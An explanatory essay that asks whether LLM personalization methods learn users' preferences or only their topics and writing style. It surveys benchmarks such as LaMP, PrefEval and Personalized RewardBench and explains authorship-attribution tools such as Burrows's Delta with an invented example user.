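# Do personalization methods learn what users prefer, or only how they write?

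## What personalization methods do and what they might learn

A large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind assistants such as ChatGPT, gives roughly the same reply to two users who type the same question, even if their preferences and writing styles differ. A *personalization method* is any procedure that changes an LLM's output for one user based on data about that user. This data, called the *user history*, consists of the user's texts, chats, ratings or choices. An ordinary model estimates p(y | x), the probability of an output y given an input x, while a personalized model estimates p(y | x, u), where u stands for the user.

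Personalization methods usually aim to match the user's preferences. A *preference* is a lasting disposition to rank some responses above others. It may rest on a *value*, something the user considers important or right, such as fairness or tradition, regardless of the words used to express it. It may also be a *style preference*, a liking for responses written in a certain way, such as short or formal ones. User histories also show which subjects a person happens to write about. They show the person's *writing style* as well, which is the words, constructions and punctuation they repeatedly choose in their own texts.

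An invented user, Robin, helps to distinguish these. Robin posts on a football forum in slang and rarely writes more than two sentences at a time, but wants an assistant to give short answers in formal English. Robin also cares about fairness, and gets angry when a club raises prices for the fans who can least afford them.

### How the methods work

The simplest methods change the model's input and leave the model itself unchanged. *LaMP* (Salemi, Mysore and colleagues, 2023) retrieves items from the user's history and puts them into the prompt, the text that the model receives before it answers. A search component picks the few items closest to the current request, either by matching words or by comparing vectors that represent meaning. This favours items on the same subject. If Robin wants help with a post about a penalty decision, the model receives Robin's earlier posts about penalties.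 *Optimization Methods for Personalizing Large Language Models through Retrieval Augmentation* (2024) also trains the search component on the quality of the outputs that its choices lead to. But a retrieved item can improve an output merely by being a good example of the task, as *Less Is Personal* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) points out, and another person's item might have helped just as much.

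A system can also summarize a user's old posts instead of pasting them into the prompt. In *Integrating Summarization and Retrieval for Enhanced Personalization via Large Language Models*, Richardson, Kar and colleagues (2023) have an LLM read the user's history in advance and write a profile, which then goes into the prompt. Their instructions to the summarizing model vary by task. For researchers, they request a summary of interests and topics, while for people who tweet, they request a template that captures punctuation, capitalization, wording and tone. The same method therefore produces a topic profile in one case and a style profile in the other, and both count as personalization.

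Other methods alter the model slightly. In *Democratizing Large Language Models via Personalized Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning*, Tan, Zeng and colleagues (2024) train a small adapter for each user, a set of extra parameters added to a shared base model whose own parameters stay fixed. By default they use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which replaces a weight matrix W with W + BA, where B and A are thin matrices that hold far fewer numbers than W. Training adjusts B and A to make the outputs in the user's history more probable. If the history holds only plain texts, such as old tweets, the adapter learns to predict each next word. For Robin, the adapter would learn to continue forum posts, and no step of the training would test whether Robin likes to read answers written that way. Researchers have not settled how many parameters each user needs. In *Does Every User Need a Private LoRA?*, Sui,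 Malla and colleagues (2026) compare a private adapter of 4.19 million parameters with a design that shares nearly all its capacity across users and fits only eight numbers to each one.

Other methods compress the user's history into vectors, lists of numbers that the model takes in alongside the words of the request. *LLMs + Persona-Plug = Personalized LLMs* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) uses an encoder to turn each past item into a vector hᵢ and the current request into a vector x. Each item gets the weight exp(x·hᵢ) / Σₖ exp(x·hₖ), so items that resemble the request count for more. The weighted sum, converted to the model's input format, becomes the user's personal vector for that request. *Beyond Retrieval* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) learns a lasting vector for each user through training, then adds one computed from the history with a learned discount for older items. *FleetPilot*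 (Du, Liu and colleagues, 2026) changes the model's internal activations, a technique known as activation steering. It runs the model on the same past exchange with relevant and with irrelevant user context, takes the difference between the activations, and adds such differences back in while the model writes a new answer. Nobody can tell from the numbers in any of these vectors whether it encodes an interest in football, a habit of using slang or a preference for brevity.

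Personalized reward models learn from a different kind of evidence, users' choices between responses. A *reward model* scores responses, or picks the one that it predicts a user will prefer. Developers usually train one on pairs of responses with a label for the better of the two, and assume that response A beats response B with probability exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))), where r is the score. The standard setup uses the same r for everybody, so if half the users want detail and the other half want brevity, the model averages them and scores detailed and brief responses about equally. *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan and colleagues, 2024) adds a hidden variable z, inferred from a few of the user's own labelled choices, and replaces r(A) with r(A, z). *A Survey on Personalized and Pluralistic Preference Alignment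 in Large Language Models* (2025) gives a general form in which the score depends on the input, the response and the user. A developer can then train the language model to earn high scores from the personalized r, or can generate several candidate answers and keep the one that scores best.

Routing turns a user's history into an instruction. In *APM*, Spohn, Girrbach and Akata (2026) train a classifier to read a user's conversations and output one style label, such as "persuasive" or its opposite. The label is added to the system prompt, the standing instructions a model reads before the user's message. Anyone can read the label, so the inference is easy to inspect, but the method can only choose from styles its designers listed. If the list covers only tone and length, a router can record that Robin likes formal answers, but it has no label for fairness.

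### The user as author and the user as reader

To find out whether any of this works, researchers need a score, and the two main kinds of benchmark define success differently.

LaMP, the benchmark that Salemi and colleagues introduced along with their retrieval method, compares a model's output with what the user did. It has seven tasks. In the three classification tasks, the model predicts which of two papers a researcher will cite, which of fifteen tags a person will give a film, or how many stars a reviewer will award. In the other four, it writes a news headline, the title of a scholarly article, an email subject line or a paraphrased tweet. The user's history consists of past inputs together with outputs "produced by or approved by the user", and the target is another output by the same person. The writing tasks are scored with ROUGE, a measure of word overlap. ROUGE-1 counts the single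 words that the output shares with the user's text, and ROUGE-L measures the longest sequence of words that appears in both in the same order, even with gaps between them.

Kumar, Viswanathan and colleagues (2024), in *LongLaMP*, extend the idea to longer texts (emails, abstracts, product reviews and Reddit posts). Their stated goal is to make the generated text as similar as possible to what the user would be expected to write, and they add METEOR, a measure that also gives credit for synonyms and shared word stems. To write a review, the model receives the product description, the user's star rating and a detailed summary of the user's experience. To write a Reddit post, it receives a summary of that post. These inputs already contain much of the content, including the user's opinion, so much of what the model still has to supply is wording.

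The other kind of benchmark concerns what the user would like to receive. For *PersonalLLM*, Zollo, Siah and colleagues (2025) collected 10,402 open-ended prompts, each with eight good answers from strong models of the time, and asked which answer a given user would choose. Each user is simulated as a weighted mixture of ten existing reward models, so user i gives response y to prompt x the score Rᵢ(x, y) = Σ wᵢᵦ RMᵦ(x, y), where RMᵦ is one of the reward models and wᵢᵦ is the weight user i places on it. The weights are drawn at random, and one setting controls how far the users differ. At low values they cluster around the individual reward models, while at high values their tastes converge. Zollo and colleagues do not claim that these mixtures closely depict human behaviour. Because the simulated users choose between answers but write no texts, a method has no writing habits to copy.

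A test can also begin with a known preference and check whether the model acts on it. *Do LLMs Recognize Your Preferences?* (Zhao, Hong and colleagues, 2025) introduces PrefEval, which has 1,000 pairs of a preference and a later question, each in three versions. The user states the preference outright in one version, reveals it by accepting or rejecting suggestions in another, and lets it slip during a conversation about something else in the third. A generic answer to the question would probably go against the preference. For example, a user who dislikes jazz asks what to do in New Orleans. The model either picks from four options or writes a reply. An *LLM judge*, a language model that rates or compares responses in place of a person, checks whether the written reply respects the preference.

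The user is an author in LaMP and LongLaMP and a reader in PersonalLLM and PrefEval. Spohn and colleagues write of chat assistants that "users consume responses and do not author them". The word "personalization" is used for both tasks, though the first resembles ghostwriting and the second resembles giving advice to someone you know. A good ghostwriter for Robin would produce two lines of slang and a good adviser would produce two lines of formal English, so each would fail at the other's job.

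The tasks overlap. People who ask an assistant to draft an email in their name may well want it to sound like them, in which case imitating their writing gives them what they prefer. The problem arises when researchers use a score from one task to support a claim about the other. For instance, Tan and colleagues describe the purpose of personalization as aligning a model's interactions and content with individual user preferences, but they evaluate their adapters on LaMP, where the target is the user's own output.

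Reader benchmarks also have a gap, since they usually replace the real reader with a simulated user or an LLM judge. *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026) argues that the person a response is personalized for should ideally judge it. The substitutes are cheaper, but their ratings may reflect general quality or the model's assumptions about what such a user would like.

### Four things a method could learn about Robin

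Suppose a method scores higher after it receives Robin's history. It could have learned Robin's topic, football, or Robin's writing style, with its slang and short sentences, but neither of these is a preference. It could also have learned one of Robin's preferences, either the style preference for short, formal answers or the value Robin places on fairness.

For example, in a reader test, Robin might ask how three flatmates should split a heating bill. Reply A recommends in three formal sentences that those with bigger rooms pay more, and compares this to how a football league shares television money. Reply B, equally formal, spends six paragraphs recommending an equal split because it is the least trouble. Robin picks A, and a method earns a point if it predicts this choice.

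In an author test, the target is a real post by Robin, two slangy lines complaining that new season-ticket prices shut out younger fans. The method receives only the post's subject, and the score measures how much the words in its output overlap with Robin's. Each of the four kinds of learning can help in both tests.

| What the method learned | Why it predicts reply A | Why it raises overlap with Robin's post |
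|---|---|---|
| Topic: football | A mentions a football league | The output uses the vocabulary of clubs, fans and tickets |
| Writing style: slang, short sentences | A is closer in length to Robin's own posts | The output contains Robin's habitual words |
| Style preference: short and formal | A is short as well as formal | A brief output carries fewer words that the post lacks |
| Value: fairness | A offers the split that Robin finds fair | The output complains about the same injustice in similar terms |

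The style preference has opposing effects on overlap in the author test, since brevity increases it and formal wording would reverse some of that gain. A benchmark reports the net result averaged over many users, so it does not show which row of the table produced that result. The problem is a *confound*, a second feature that varies with the one of interest, so that the data cannot show which of them matters.

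Breaking the confound requires test cases in which the four factors differ. A question about heating bills, with no football in either reply, removes the effect of topic. If two replies have the same length and content but one is casual and the other formal, a method that has learned only how Robin writes in the forum posts will choose the one Robin likes less. Some recent work makes this separation explicit. Spohn and colleagues list the traits of a user's prompts separately from the traits of the responses the user prefers, and *Do Implicit Personalization and Explicit Styles Conflict?* (2026) treats user-specific behaviour and an explicit style instruction as separate things that a system has to balance.

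Another tool is the *wrong-user control*, which replaces a user's history with someone else's and measures the change in score. The interpretation depends on whose history is used. If a gardener's history replaces Robin's, topic, style and preferences all change at once, and any of them could cause a drop in the score. If the replacement comes from another football fan, the topic stays roughly the same, so a drop points to something more particular to Robin. *Less Is Personal* uses replacement records that match the originals in subject, relevance to the request and length, so the main remaining difference is what the other person did in a similar situation. Even then, a drop could come from how Robin writes or from what Robin likes.

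### Terms from the study of authorship

Much of the vocabulary for discussing style comes from research on authorship, which has long studied the related problem of telling writers apart. *Authorship attribution* means picking the author of a text from a set of candidates, and *authorship verification* means deciding whether two texts share an author. Both rely on a *stylistic fingerprint*, the part of a writing style that helps to identify its author, whether or not it reveals anything about the author's preferences. Robin's way of using "but" might be part of such a fingerprint. "But" is a *function word*, a grammatical word like "the" or "of" that carries little subject matter.

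Current systems often represent style with an *author embedding*, a learned vector for a text or a set of texts. Training places texts by the same author close together and texts by different authors further apart. The most widely used model of this kind is LUAR (Learning Universal Authorship Representations). If Robin is the only football fan among the candidates, such a model can identify Robin's posts by topic, without using style. This is an example of *topic leakage*, an overlap of topics between training and test data that lets a model succeed by using subject matter when it is meant to use style. The weakness tends to show under *domain shift*, a change of topic, genre, platform or period between training and test texts, as when a model trained on Robin's forum posts has to recognize Robin's letter to a landlord.

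## Three views of what the gains show

Researchers interpret the same gains differently because more than one kind of learning could produce a higher score. On the *preference view*, personalization methods learn what users value and like. On the *fingerprint view*, they learn what users write about and how they write. On the *style-as-preference view*, these partly overlap, since users also care about how a response is written. Few papers argue for any of these views outright. Researchers mostly reveal their views through the tests they build and the words they use to describe the results.

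### The preference view

The case for the preference view runs as follows:

1. Two responses to a question can be equally accurate and helpful in general and still suit one user unequally well.
2. Researchers can build pairs of such responses and check that neither wording nor general quality gives away the one that suits the user.
3. Methods that have the user's data pick or write the suitable response more often than methods that lack it.
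4. With wording and general quality excluded, only knowledge of the user's preferences can explain this advantage.

Conclusion: personalization methods learn users' preferences.

In *Personalized RewardBench*, Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) set out to build the kind of pairs that premise 2 requires. They drew on *LaMP-QA*, a benchmark that Salemi and Zamani (2025) made from posts on the question-and-answer site StackExchange. Each post has a title that asks a question and a longer description of what the asker needs. A model under test sees the title and the asker's earlier posts, but not the description. An LLM turns the description into a rubric, a list of points that an answer to this person should cover. Annotators checked a sample of the rubrics and gave them an average of 4.9 out of 5 for matching the askers' stated needs.

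For each of 2,830 questions, Ma and colleagues had Gemini 3 Flash write two answers of at most 100 words. Both prompts contain the question and up to ten of the user's earlier posts, and tell the model to match the user's tone, level of detail and format. The prompt for the "chosen" answer presents the rubric as points the user expects to see, while the prompt for the "rejected" answer presents the same list as points the user does not expect and the model should avoid. The two answers should therefore not differ in how well they imitate the user's style.

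Five annotators then rated every answer from 1 to 5. On the personal rubric, the chosen answers averaged 4.84 to 4.93 across three subject areas, and the rejected ones averaged 1.44 to 1.49. The rejected answers also scored lower for helpfulness, by 0.40 to 0.67 points depending on the area, and somewhat lower for relevance and factual accuracy. The ratings therefore don't fully support Ma and colleagues' conclusion that the two sets are equally good in general and differ only in personal fit.

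A reward model passes an item if it ranks the chosen answer higher, so guessing would give 50%. Of the 17 general-purpose models tested, Gemini 3 Flash did best, with 72.4% on arts and entertainment, 75.9% on lifestyle and 75.5% on society and culture. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.1 scored between 65% and 74%. When also given the rubric, Gemini 3 Flash scored 98% to 99%. Ma and colleagues treat the gap of more than 20 points as the part of the task that depends on the individual.

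However, the general-purpose models reached these scores, including the 76% accuracy, without seeing any user history. Ma and colleagues attribute the 76% to an overlap between personal rubrics and qualities that nearly everyone likes, such as clear structure and practical advice.

Giving reward models a user's history had mixed results. Pasting the user's earlier posts into the prompt made general reward models less accurate. Ma and colleagues also trained a planner, a model that guesses the rubric from the question and the history, and passed its guess to the reward models. This restored the lost accuracy and often raised it above the score without a history. They also tested five kinds of personalized reward model, including the variational method of Poddar and colleagues. Adding user information helped in 12 of 15 comparisons with an eight-billion-parameter base model, but in only 5 of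 15 with a three-billion-parameter one.

LaMP-QA itself better supports premise 3. In Salemi and Zamani's tests, GPT-4o-mini averaged 0.468 without a history, 0.471 with the asker's own posts and 0.374 with a random user's posts. A planner that used the asker's posts raised the score to 0.534, but some of that gain may reflect what askers in general want, because the planner had trained on rubrics from thousands of other people.

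### Checks for stylistic shortcuts

An LLM might word its answers differently when it follows two different prompts, and a reward model could then pick the chosen answer by its writing style. Ma and colleagues ran three checks for this.

The first check measured word overlap. The two answers in a pair share many words (the average ROUGE-1 score is about 0.4), but the chosen answers overlap with the rubric 1.6 to 1.8 times as much as the rejected ones do. This suggests that the answers differ in what they cover. However, the chosen answers also name the rubric's subjects more often, so the check is evidence against a shortcut based on style but does not rule out one based on topic.

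Ma and colleagues next trained two simple classifiers to tell chosen from rejected answers by style alone. One used the frequencies of 150 function words. The other used five measures: length in tokens, average sentence length, vocabulary variety, punctuation density and number of sentences. Neither got above 65%, and Ma and colleagues infer that style cannot reliably separate the answers. Yet the classifiers beat chance by 11 to 15 points, and in arts and entertainment the one based on function words matched GPT-5.1 at about 65%. The comparison favors the classifiers, because they had trained on answers from this benchmark and GPT-5.1 had not. Even so, the pairs contain a stylistic signal that a method could learn if it trained on them.

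In the last check, another LLM paraphrased every answer, changing the vocabulary and syntax but keeping the meaning. The accuracy of six reward models changed by between −2.1 and +0.8 points. If the models had relied on particular phrases, their accuracy should have dropped further. However, the baseline figures are puzzling, because one model starts at 62.0% in this test but averages 68.5% in the main results. That difference is three times as large as the biggest change from paraphrasing. The six models also saw no user history, so the test covered only judgements that were not personalized.

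### What a rubric measures

Even if the checks do exclude style, it is unclear whether a list of what someone wants to know captures that person's values, a set of topics, or both. Ma and colleagues print one case in full, in which a user asks whether to tell a supervisor about being bored with a PhD. The rubric includes communication with the supervisor, a comparison of research methods, a possible middle ground, and the effects on motivation and productivity. The chosen answer recommends an open conversation and a change of method. The rejected answer recommends moving towards the subjects that excite the user and leaves out the supervisor.

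A judge can tell which answer addresses the question without knowing anything about this user. The user's history would help, but perhaps only through its topics, since the user also discussed the supervisor, motivation and productivity in earlier posts. The rubric items are subjects to cover, taken from the description of a single problem, so they don't necessarily reflect a lasting preference.

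Other rubrics may come closer to values. If Robin, who cares about fairness, asks how to split the heating bill and mentions that one flatmate has just lost a job, the rubric might include "ability to pay" because of what Robin considers right. But in LaMP-QA, an LLM judge gives each item 0, 1 or 2 points for how well the response addresses it, so a reply that discussed ability to pay at length and then advised Robin to ignore it could score well. Personalized RewardBench has a similar limit, because its rejected answers were produced with instructions to leave out the rubric's points, never to take the opposite side of a moral question. These rubrics therefore measure which topics a response covers, and they capture a user's values only when those values led the user to ask about a topic.

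### Stated preferences, writing samples and choices

Zhao and colleagues' PrefEval benchmark is harder to pass by matching topics or style. An assistant that recommends jazz clubs to someone who dislikes jazz fails, even though it stays on topic. Ten turns after a user had stated a preference, most of the models tested, which date from 2024 or earlier, followed it in fewer than 10% of their replies.

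The models often had the information but did not use it. When a prompt reminded them to consider the user's preferences, Gemini 1.5 Pro went from 7% to 91% on questions about restaurants, and OpenAI's o1-preview went from 50% to 98%. With the reminder, o1-preview still scored 98% after 300 turns, but Gemini 1.5 Pro scored only 5%. Implied preferences were generally harder to follow than stated ones. Zhao and colleagues also fine-tuned a small model on 80% of the benchmark's topics, and it became much better at following preferences on the other 20%. Matching topics would not explain this improvement, so the model had learned a general habit of acting on what users say.

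Later work suggests that newer models have similar weaknesses. In *BenchPreS* (2026), ten models could recall every relevant preference but had trouble applying the right ones in a given context. *Towards Natural Personalization* (2026) reports that models followed preferences less well as conversations grew from about 2,000 to 142,000 tokens, and that the decline was more obvious in the GPT-5 series than in other models.

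PrefEval shows that a model can act on a preference unrelated to how the user writes. But when users state a preference or reveal it in passing, the model only has to remember and apply a single sentence. In the version where users accept or reject suggestions, the model comes closest to learning a taste from behaviour.

*Aligning LLMs by Predicting Preferences from User Writing Samples* (Aroca-Ouellette, Mackraz and colleagues, 2025) presents PROSE, a method meant to infer a user's preferences from texts the user wrote. An LLM drafts a text, compares it with the user's own version, and revises a written description of the user's preferences to reduce the difference. It then drafts again from the new description, for up to five rounds. Then the LLM splits the description into parts, such as "use emojis", and checks each part against the user's other samples. PROSE drops the parts that too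 few samples support.

GPT-4o played the users, each with a hidden list of preferences. An LLM judge rated how clearly the output showed each item on the list, from −2 to 2. The average was −1.00 for a model that knew nothing about the user and 1.83 for one that had the true list. PROSE scored 1.07 and an earlier method, CIPHER, scored 0.14. The reported 33% improvement is the difference between PROSE and CIPHER divided by the difference between 1.83 and −1.00. Simply showing the model the user's samples scored 1.37 on average, higher than PROSE, and combining the two scored 1.49. In a study with 16 people, participants preferred the combination to samples alone in 69.4% of comparisons.

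Another measure from the same study gives less support to the claim that PROSE infers preferences more accurately. When a judge compared the inferred descriptions with the true lists, PROSE scored 1.49 and the better version of CIPHER 1.46, while the true lists scored 3.87. PROSE's descriptions were hardly better than CIPHER's, even though its texts were much better. Most of the preferences are instructions about style, such as writing like a tweet or an old radio broadcast, and the simulated users always write the way they want the assistant to write. Robin doesn't, so PROSE would probably conclude wrongly from Robin's forum posts that Robin wants slang.

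Choices between responses avoid this problem, because the user need not have written any of the options. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *When Personalization Meets Reality*, compared eight methods on three sets of choices and found that the gains depend on how much users disagree:

| Dataset | Users | Pairs on which at least one user disagrees with another | Gain from personalization |
|---|---|---|---|
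| P-SOUPS | 6 simulated, with opposed preferences | 100% | Largest |
| PersonalLLM | 8 simulated, each a different reward model | 87% | Substantial |
| TL;DR summaries | 5 human annotators | 49% | Small |

On P-SOUPS, where disagreement was strongest, the methods differed by as much as 36%. In PersonalLLM, a standard reward model failed to capture the choices of one simulated user, who agreed with the majority on only 33% of pairs, but a separate reward model for that user did capture them. This fits the preference view well. If the methods had learned only what makes a response good in general, the gains would not grow with disagreement, and an unusual user would not benefit. Personalization also lowered scores on tests of safety and reasoning by up to 20%.

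The weak point of this evidence is the users it relies on. In the one dataset with human choices, the majority's choice already matched each annotator's 81% to 87% of the time, which left little to personalize. The simulated users are perfectly consistent, which Dong and colleagues consider unrealistic. Style is also one of the three dimensions on which the P-SOUPS users differ. *UXBench Pro* (2026) also finds no general benefit from knowing the user. Responses written with a user profile won 45.2% of comparisons against those written without one, or 49.9% when each group of users counted equally. Profiles helped most when the right response depended on the user and the conversation had not yet revealed enough about that user.

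### The fingerprint view

The opposing case rests on an analogy with authorship research:

1. Authorship models learn from texts labelled with their authors. They can score well through topic leakage, without relying on style.
2. Many personalization methods learn from the same kind of data, texts labelled with the user who wrote them, and their scores rise as their output comes closer to other texts by that user.
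3. In such data a person's topics, writing habits and preferences occur together, and training favours whatever predicts the target most easily.
4. Topics and habitual wording are visible on the surface of a text, whereas a preference usually takes inference.

Conclusion: methods that had learned only topics and stylistic fingerprints would also score better, so the gains are no evidence that methods learn preferences.

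This conclusion is about what the scores can show. The analogy alone cannot establish the stronger claim that the methods learn only how users write.

Premise 2 fits LaMP and LongLaMP, which supply only one reference response for each task, as *Learning from Natural Language Feedback for Personalized Question Answering* (2025) points out. Researchers rely on the user's own text for a practical reason. According to *ExPerT* (Salemi, Killingback and Zamani, 2025), only the user can reliably assess personalized text, but researchers cannot feasibly bring the same people back for every study. An old text by the user therefore substitutes for the user's judgement, and a method scores higher when its output resembles that text.

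The instructions given to some LLM judges create the same incentive. The rubric in *Do Implicit Personalization and Explicit Styles Conflict?* gives its top mark only to responses that closely match the user's personality in tone and fit the user's likely preference "as indicated by the reference". Resemblance to the user's text therefore counts as evidence of preference by definition. The top mark also requires an "empathetic, engaging, and concise" tone, which would suit some personalities much better than others.

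A simple wrong-user control does not answer the objection because it also changes the topics, as Romanova, Kiselev and colleagues (2026) argue in *Not Your Diary, Just Your Topic*.

The analogy is weakest where the data contain choices. An authorship dataset records what people wrote, but not what they considered and rejected. A preference dataset can show which of two answers a user chose after reading both. When both answers address the same subject, topic is roughly constant, and neither answer shows the user's own writing style. Choices can also separate individual taste from general quality. *CoPA*, by Su, Liu and colleagues, uses cases where an individual's choice goes against the community's consensus to identify six factors that matter in personalized answers.

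But choices and ratings have confounds too. *Can Large Language Models Understand Preferences in Personalized Recommendation?* (Tan, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) found that two simple averages, of the user's past ratings and of the item's ratings, rivalled LLM-based methods at predicting Amazon ratings. Some reviewers are generous and some products are better than others, so a model can predict many ratings without knowing anyone's taste.

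To remove both effects, they grouped people who had bought the same item at about the same time and subtracted each person's average rating from their rating of the item. Models then had to rank the people in each group by this adjusted rating. A perfect ranking scores 1 and random guessing averages 0. The best of 19 models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 0.18. Those models are now old, but the result shows that much of a model's apparent success in predicting ratings can disappear once generosity and item quality no longer help.

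Choices may also reflect fairly simple features of responses. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) analysed seven preference datasets and found that a small number of interpretable features explain most of what the choices encode. They predicted choices better when they gave each annotator individual weights on the more subjective features. A model that learns such weights has learned something about what a person prefers, although a weight does not show which value, if any, lies behind the preference.

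The exception for choices also does not apply to the most-used author benchmarks, because LaMP provides a history but no preference labels. *Rethinking Personalized Generation* (2026) tests how much such labels add on another benchmark, XRec. A ranking model given only a text profile of each user matched, within the noise, the variational method of Poddar and colleagues, which had the user's labelled choices. This could mean that texts reveal as much about preferences as choices do, or that ROUGE-L, the metric used to score outputs, missed what the choices added.

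The two fields also differ in how they treat topic. Authorship research aims to recognize a writer on any subject, so topic is a nuisance by definition. In personalization, topic can be useful, since an assistant that remembers Robin's interest in football may serve Robin better. Someone who holds the fingerprint view can accept this but would object to calling that knowledge a preference, or to treating it as evidence that the assistant knows what Robin thinks is fair.

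### The style-as-preference view

Both cases so far treat style as something to exclude before the study of preferences can begin. Many researchers who work on personalization would not accept this, for the following reasons:

1. People have preferences about how responses are written as well as about what they say.
2. When people ask a model to write in their name, they often want the result to sound like them.

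Learning a user's style can be a way of learning their preferences, so evidence that a method has learned style does not show that it has failed to learn preferences.

The view that style is itself a preference is close to a standard definition of personalization. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) describes the goal of personalization as matching an individual's preferences in both content and style. *PrefReward* (2026) gives the example of a writing assistant that keeps to a user's preference for concise or expressive wording across tasks. Spohn and colleagues assume that users have unstated preferences about tone, length and formality, and treat inferring them as the problem to solve. On this view, PROSE's reliance on instructions about style is not a flaw, because someone who wants emails to sound sharply critical has a preference like any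 other.

The argument shows that learning style does not rule out learning preferences. It does not extend to gains that come from topics, because writing often about football is not a way of ranking responses. A style preference also differs from a value. A model could learn to give Robin two formal sentences every time and still recommend the split of the heating bill that Robin finds unfair.

The argument also does not settle whether the user wants the style a method has learned. Premise 2 covers only ghostwriting. For advice, we would need separate evidence that Robin likes to read the style Robin writes in. Researchers have begun to build tests around mismatches of this general kind. *VIBE-Bench* (2026), for instance, uses synthetic conversations about careers and emotions in which a user's profile and preferences do not match.

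A model can also appear to know a user's style preference without having inferred it. Spohn and colleagues note that long, polite and cautious answers may please a judge whoever the user is, and that a model may rely on stereotypes about which kinds of people like which styles. They therefore assign style preferences to user attributes at random, so that a model can discover the link only from the conversation history.

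### Four disputed questions

The three views make different predictions at four points, and experiments can test each of them.

1. **Does the gain come from the user or from the topics in the history?** If the fingerprint view is right about topics, another person's history on the same subjects should help nearly as much as the user's own. The preference view predicts a clear loss.

2. **Does personalized text reproduce its author's style?** A model can receive someone's writing and continue to write in its own manner. If that is the usual result, imitation cannot explain much of the gain, and topic becomes the likelier explanation wherever preferences are not involved.

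3. **Can a method learn a preferred style that differs from the user's own?** The style-as-preference view is at its most convincing when the two coincide. Users like Robin, for whom they differ, show whether a method has learned a preference or has copied a habit.

4. **Which does a model follow when a user's values favour one response and style favours the other?** Most datasets let the two point the same way, so a model can choose correctly without having learned the value. Researchers built the Deep Value Benchmark to set them against each other.

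## Function words as a sign of authorship, and how topic affects them

To test whether personalized text reproduces its author's style, researchers must measure style separately from topic. The classic way to attempt this is to count function words, because even a short text contains many of them. Grieve (2023), in *Register variation explains stylometric authorship analysis*, studied British newspaper columns of a little over 1,000 words each. A typical column contained "the" 65 times, and even the rarest of the 50 most common function words appeared about once per column on average. An analyst can therefore compare almost any two texts on the same words. A topic word such as "penalty", by contrast, may appear ten times in one week of Robin's posts and not at all in the next.

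Function words also seem independent of topic, since nobody can write for long about football, tax or gardening without "the" and "of". But writers have some choice in how often they use these words. One might write "the anger of the fans" and another "fans' anger", and over thousands of words such choices add up to different rates of use.

### The Federalist Papers

*Measuring the Usefulness of Function Words for Authorship Attribution* (Argamon and Levitan, 2005) traces the idea to a study of the Federalist Papers. In 1787 and 1788, Alexander Hamilton, James Madison and John Jay anonymously published 77 newspaper essays urging New York to ratify the US Constitution. Historians later disagreed about whether Hamilton or Madison wrote 12 of them.

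Hamilton and Madison wrote very similar prose. Their sentences averaged 34.55 and 34.59 words, as the statisticians Mosteller and Wallace (1963) report in *Inference in an Authorship Problem*. But Hamilton used "upon" about three times per thousand words, and Madison about once in six thousand. Mosteller and Wallace avoided words like "war", whose rate depends on whether an essay discusses armies or voting. They called such words contextual, and looked for words whose rates stayed nearly the same across topics. They started with 165 candidates, most of them function words, and kept 30.

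They combined the evidence with Bayes' theorem, which multiplies a person's initial odds on who wrote a paper by a likelihood ratio. The ratio is the probability of the observed word count if Hamilton wrote the paper, divided by its probability if Madison did. In one of their simplified examples, Hamilton uses "also" 0.25 times per thousand words and Madison 0.5 times. The probability that "also" appears four times in a 2,000-word paper is then 0.00158 if Hamilton wrote it and 0.0153 if Madison did, so that count favours Madison by about ten to one. Multiplying the ratios for many words can produce enormous odds.

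The evidence favoured Madison for all 12 papers. It was weakest for No. 55, with odds of 80 to 1 after Mosteller and Wallace adjusted for several sources of exaggeration, and next weakest for No. 56, at 800 to 1. To their surprise, common words such as "to", "by" and "of" contributed more than rarer ones such as "whilst", a word that pointed to Madison. But they warned that pronouns and auxiliary verbs are "dangerously contextual" and that other function words are "not entirely safe".

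### Burrows's Delta, step by step

Many later studies use a simpler method, Delta, which John Burrows introduced in 2002. It measures how far apart two texts, or two collections of texts, are in their use of common words:

1. Count each chosen word in each text.
2. Divide by the length of the text to get the word's relative frequency, f.
3. Standardize. Take the word's mean frequency μ and standard deviation σ across a reference collection, and compute z = (f − μ) / σ. A z-score of +2 means that the text uses the word two standard deviations more often than average.
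4. For each word, take the absolute difference between the two texts' z-scores, then average over all n words: Δ(A, B) = (1/n) Σ |zᵢ(A) − zᵢ(B)|.

The analyst attributes a disputed text to the candidate with the smallest Delta. Some descriptions, such as the one in *Outliers or Key Profiles?*, add up the differences without dividing by n, which leaves the ranking of candidates unchanged. Without standardizing, "the" would dominate the comparison, because its rate can vary by tens of uses per thousand words and the rate of "but" by only a few.

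This example of the method uses invented numbers. An anonymous account on the football forum has posted 2,000 words about recent matches. The account is Robin's, but the analyst knows only that it belongs to either Robin or another fan, Sam. The posts contain "the" 116 times, "but" 18 times and "I" 24 times, or 58, 9 and 12 uses per thousand words. The table shows rates per thousand words, with z-scores in brackets.

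| Invented data | "the" | "but" | "I" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference collection: mean, standard deviation | 50, 10 | 6, 2 | 20, 10 |
| Robin's known posts | 60 (+1.0) | 10 (+2.0) | 10 (−1.0) |
| Sam's known posts | 45 (−0.5) | 5 (−0.5) | 30 (+1.0) |
| Anonymous posts about matches | 58 (+0.8) | 9 (+1.5) | 12 (−0.8) |
| Anonymous posts about a knee injury | 42 (−0.8) | 9 (+1.5) | 35 (+1.5) |

For the posts about matches, the distance is (0.2 + 0.5 + 0.2) / 3 = 0.30 to Robin and (1.3 + 2.0 + 1.8) / 3 = 1.70 to Sam, so Delta correctly attributes the posts to Robin.

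Robin then uses the same account to write about a knee injury. The posts use "I" far more often, and "the" less often because they no longer mention the referee, the ball and the league. The distance to Robin rises to (1.8 + 0.5 + 2.5) / 3 = 1.60, while the distance to Sam falls to (0.3 + 2.0 + 0.5) / 3 = 0.93. Delta now attributes the posts to Sam, although Robin uses "but" as often as before. Dropping the pronoun, in line with Mosteller and Wallace's warning, would produce only a tie at 1.15, because the rate of "the" also changed with the topic.

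Real analyses use dozens or hundreds of words, so one or two of them rarely decide the result. Evert, Proisl and colleagues (2017) found in *Understanding and explaining Delta measures for authorship attribution* that the overall pattern of which words a person uses more or less than average is a better sign of authorship than the size of the deviations or any single word. But a longer list doesn't remove the problem in the example if a change of topic shifts the frequencies of many words together.

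### Evidence that function words identify authors

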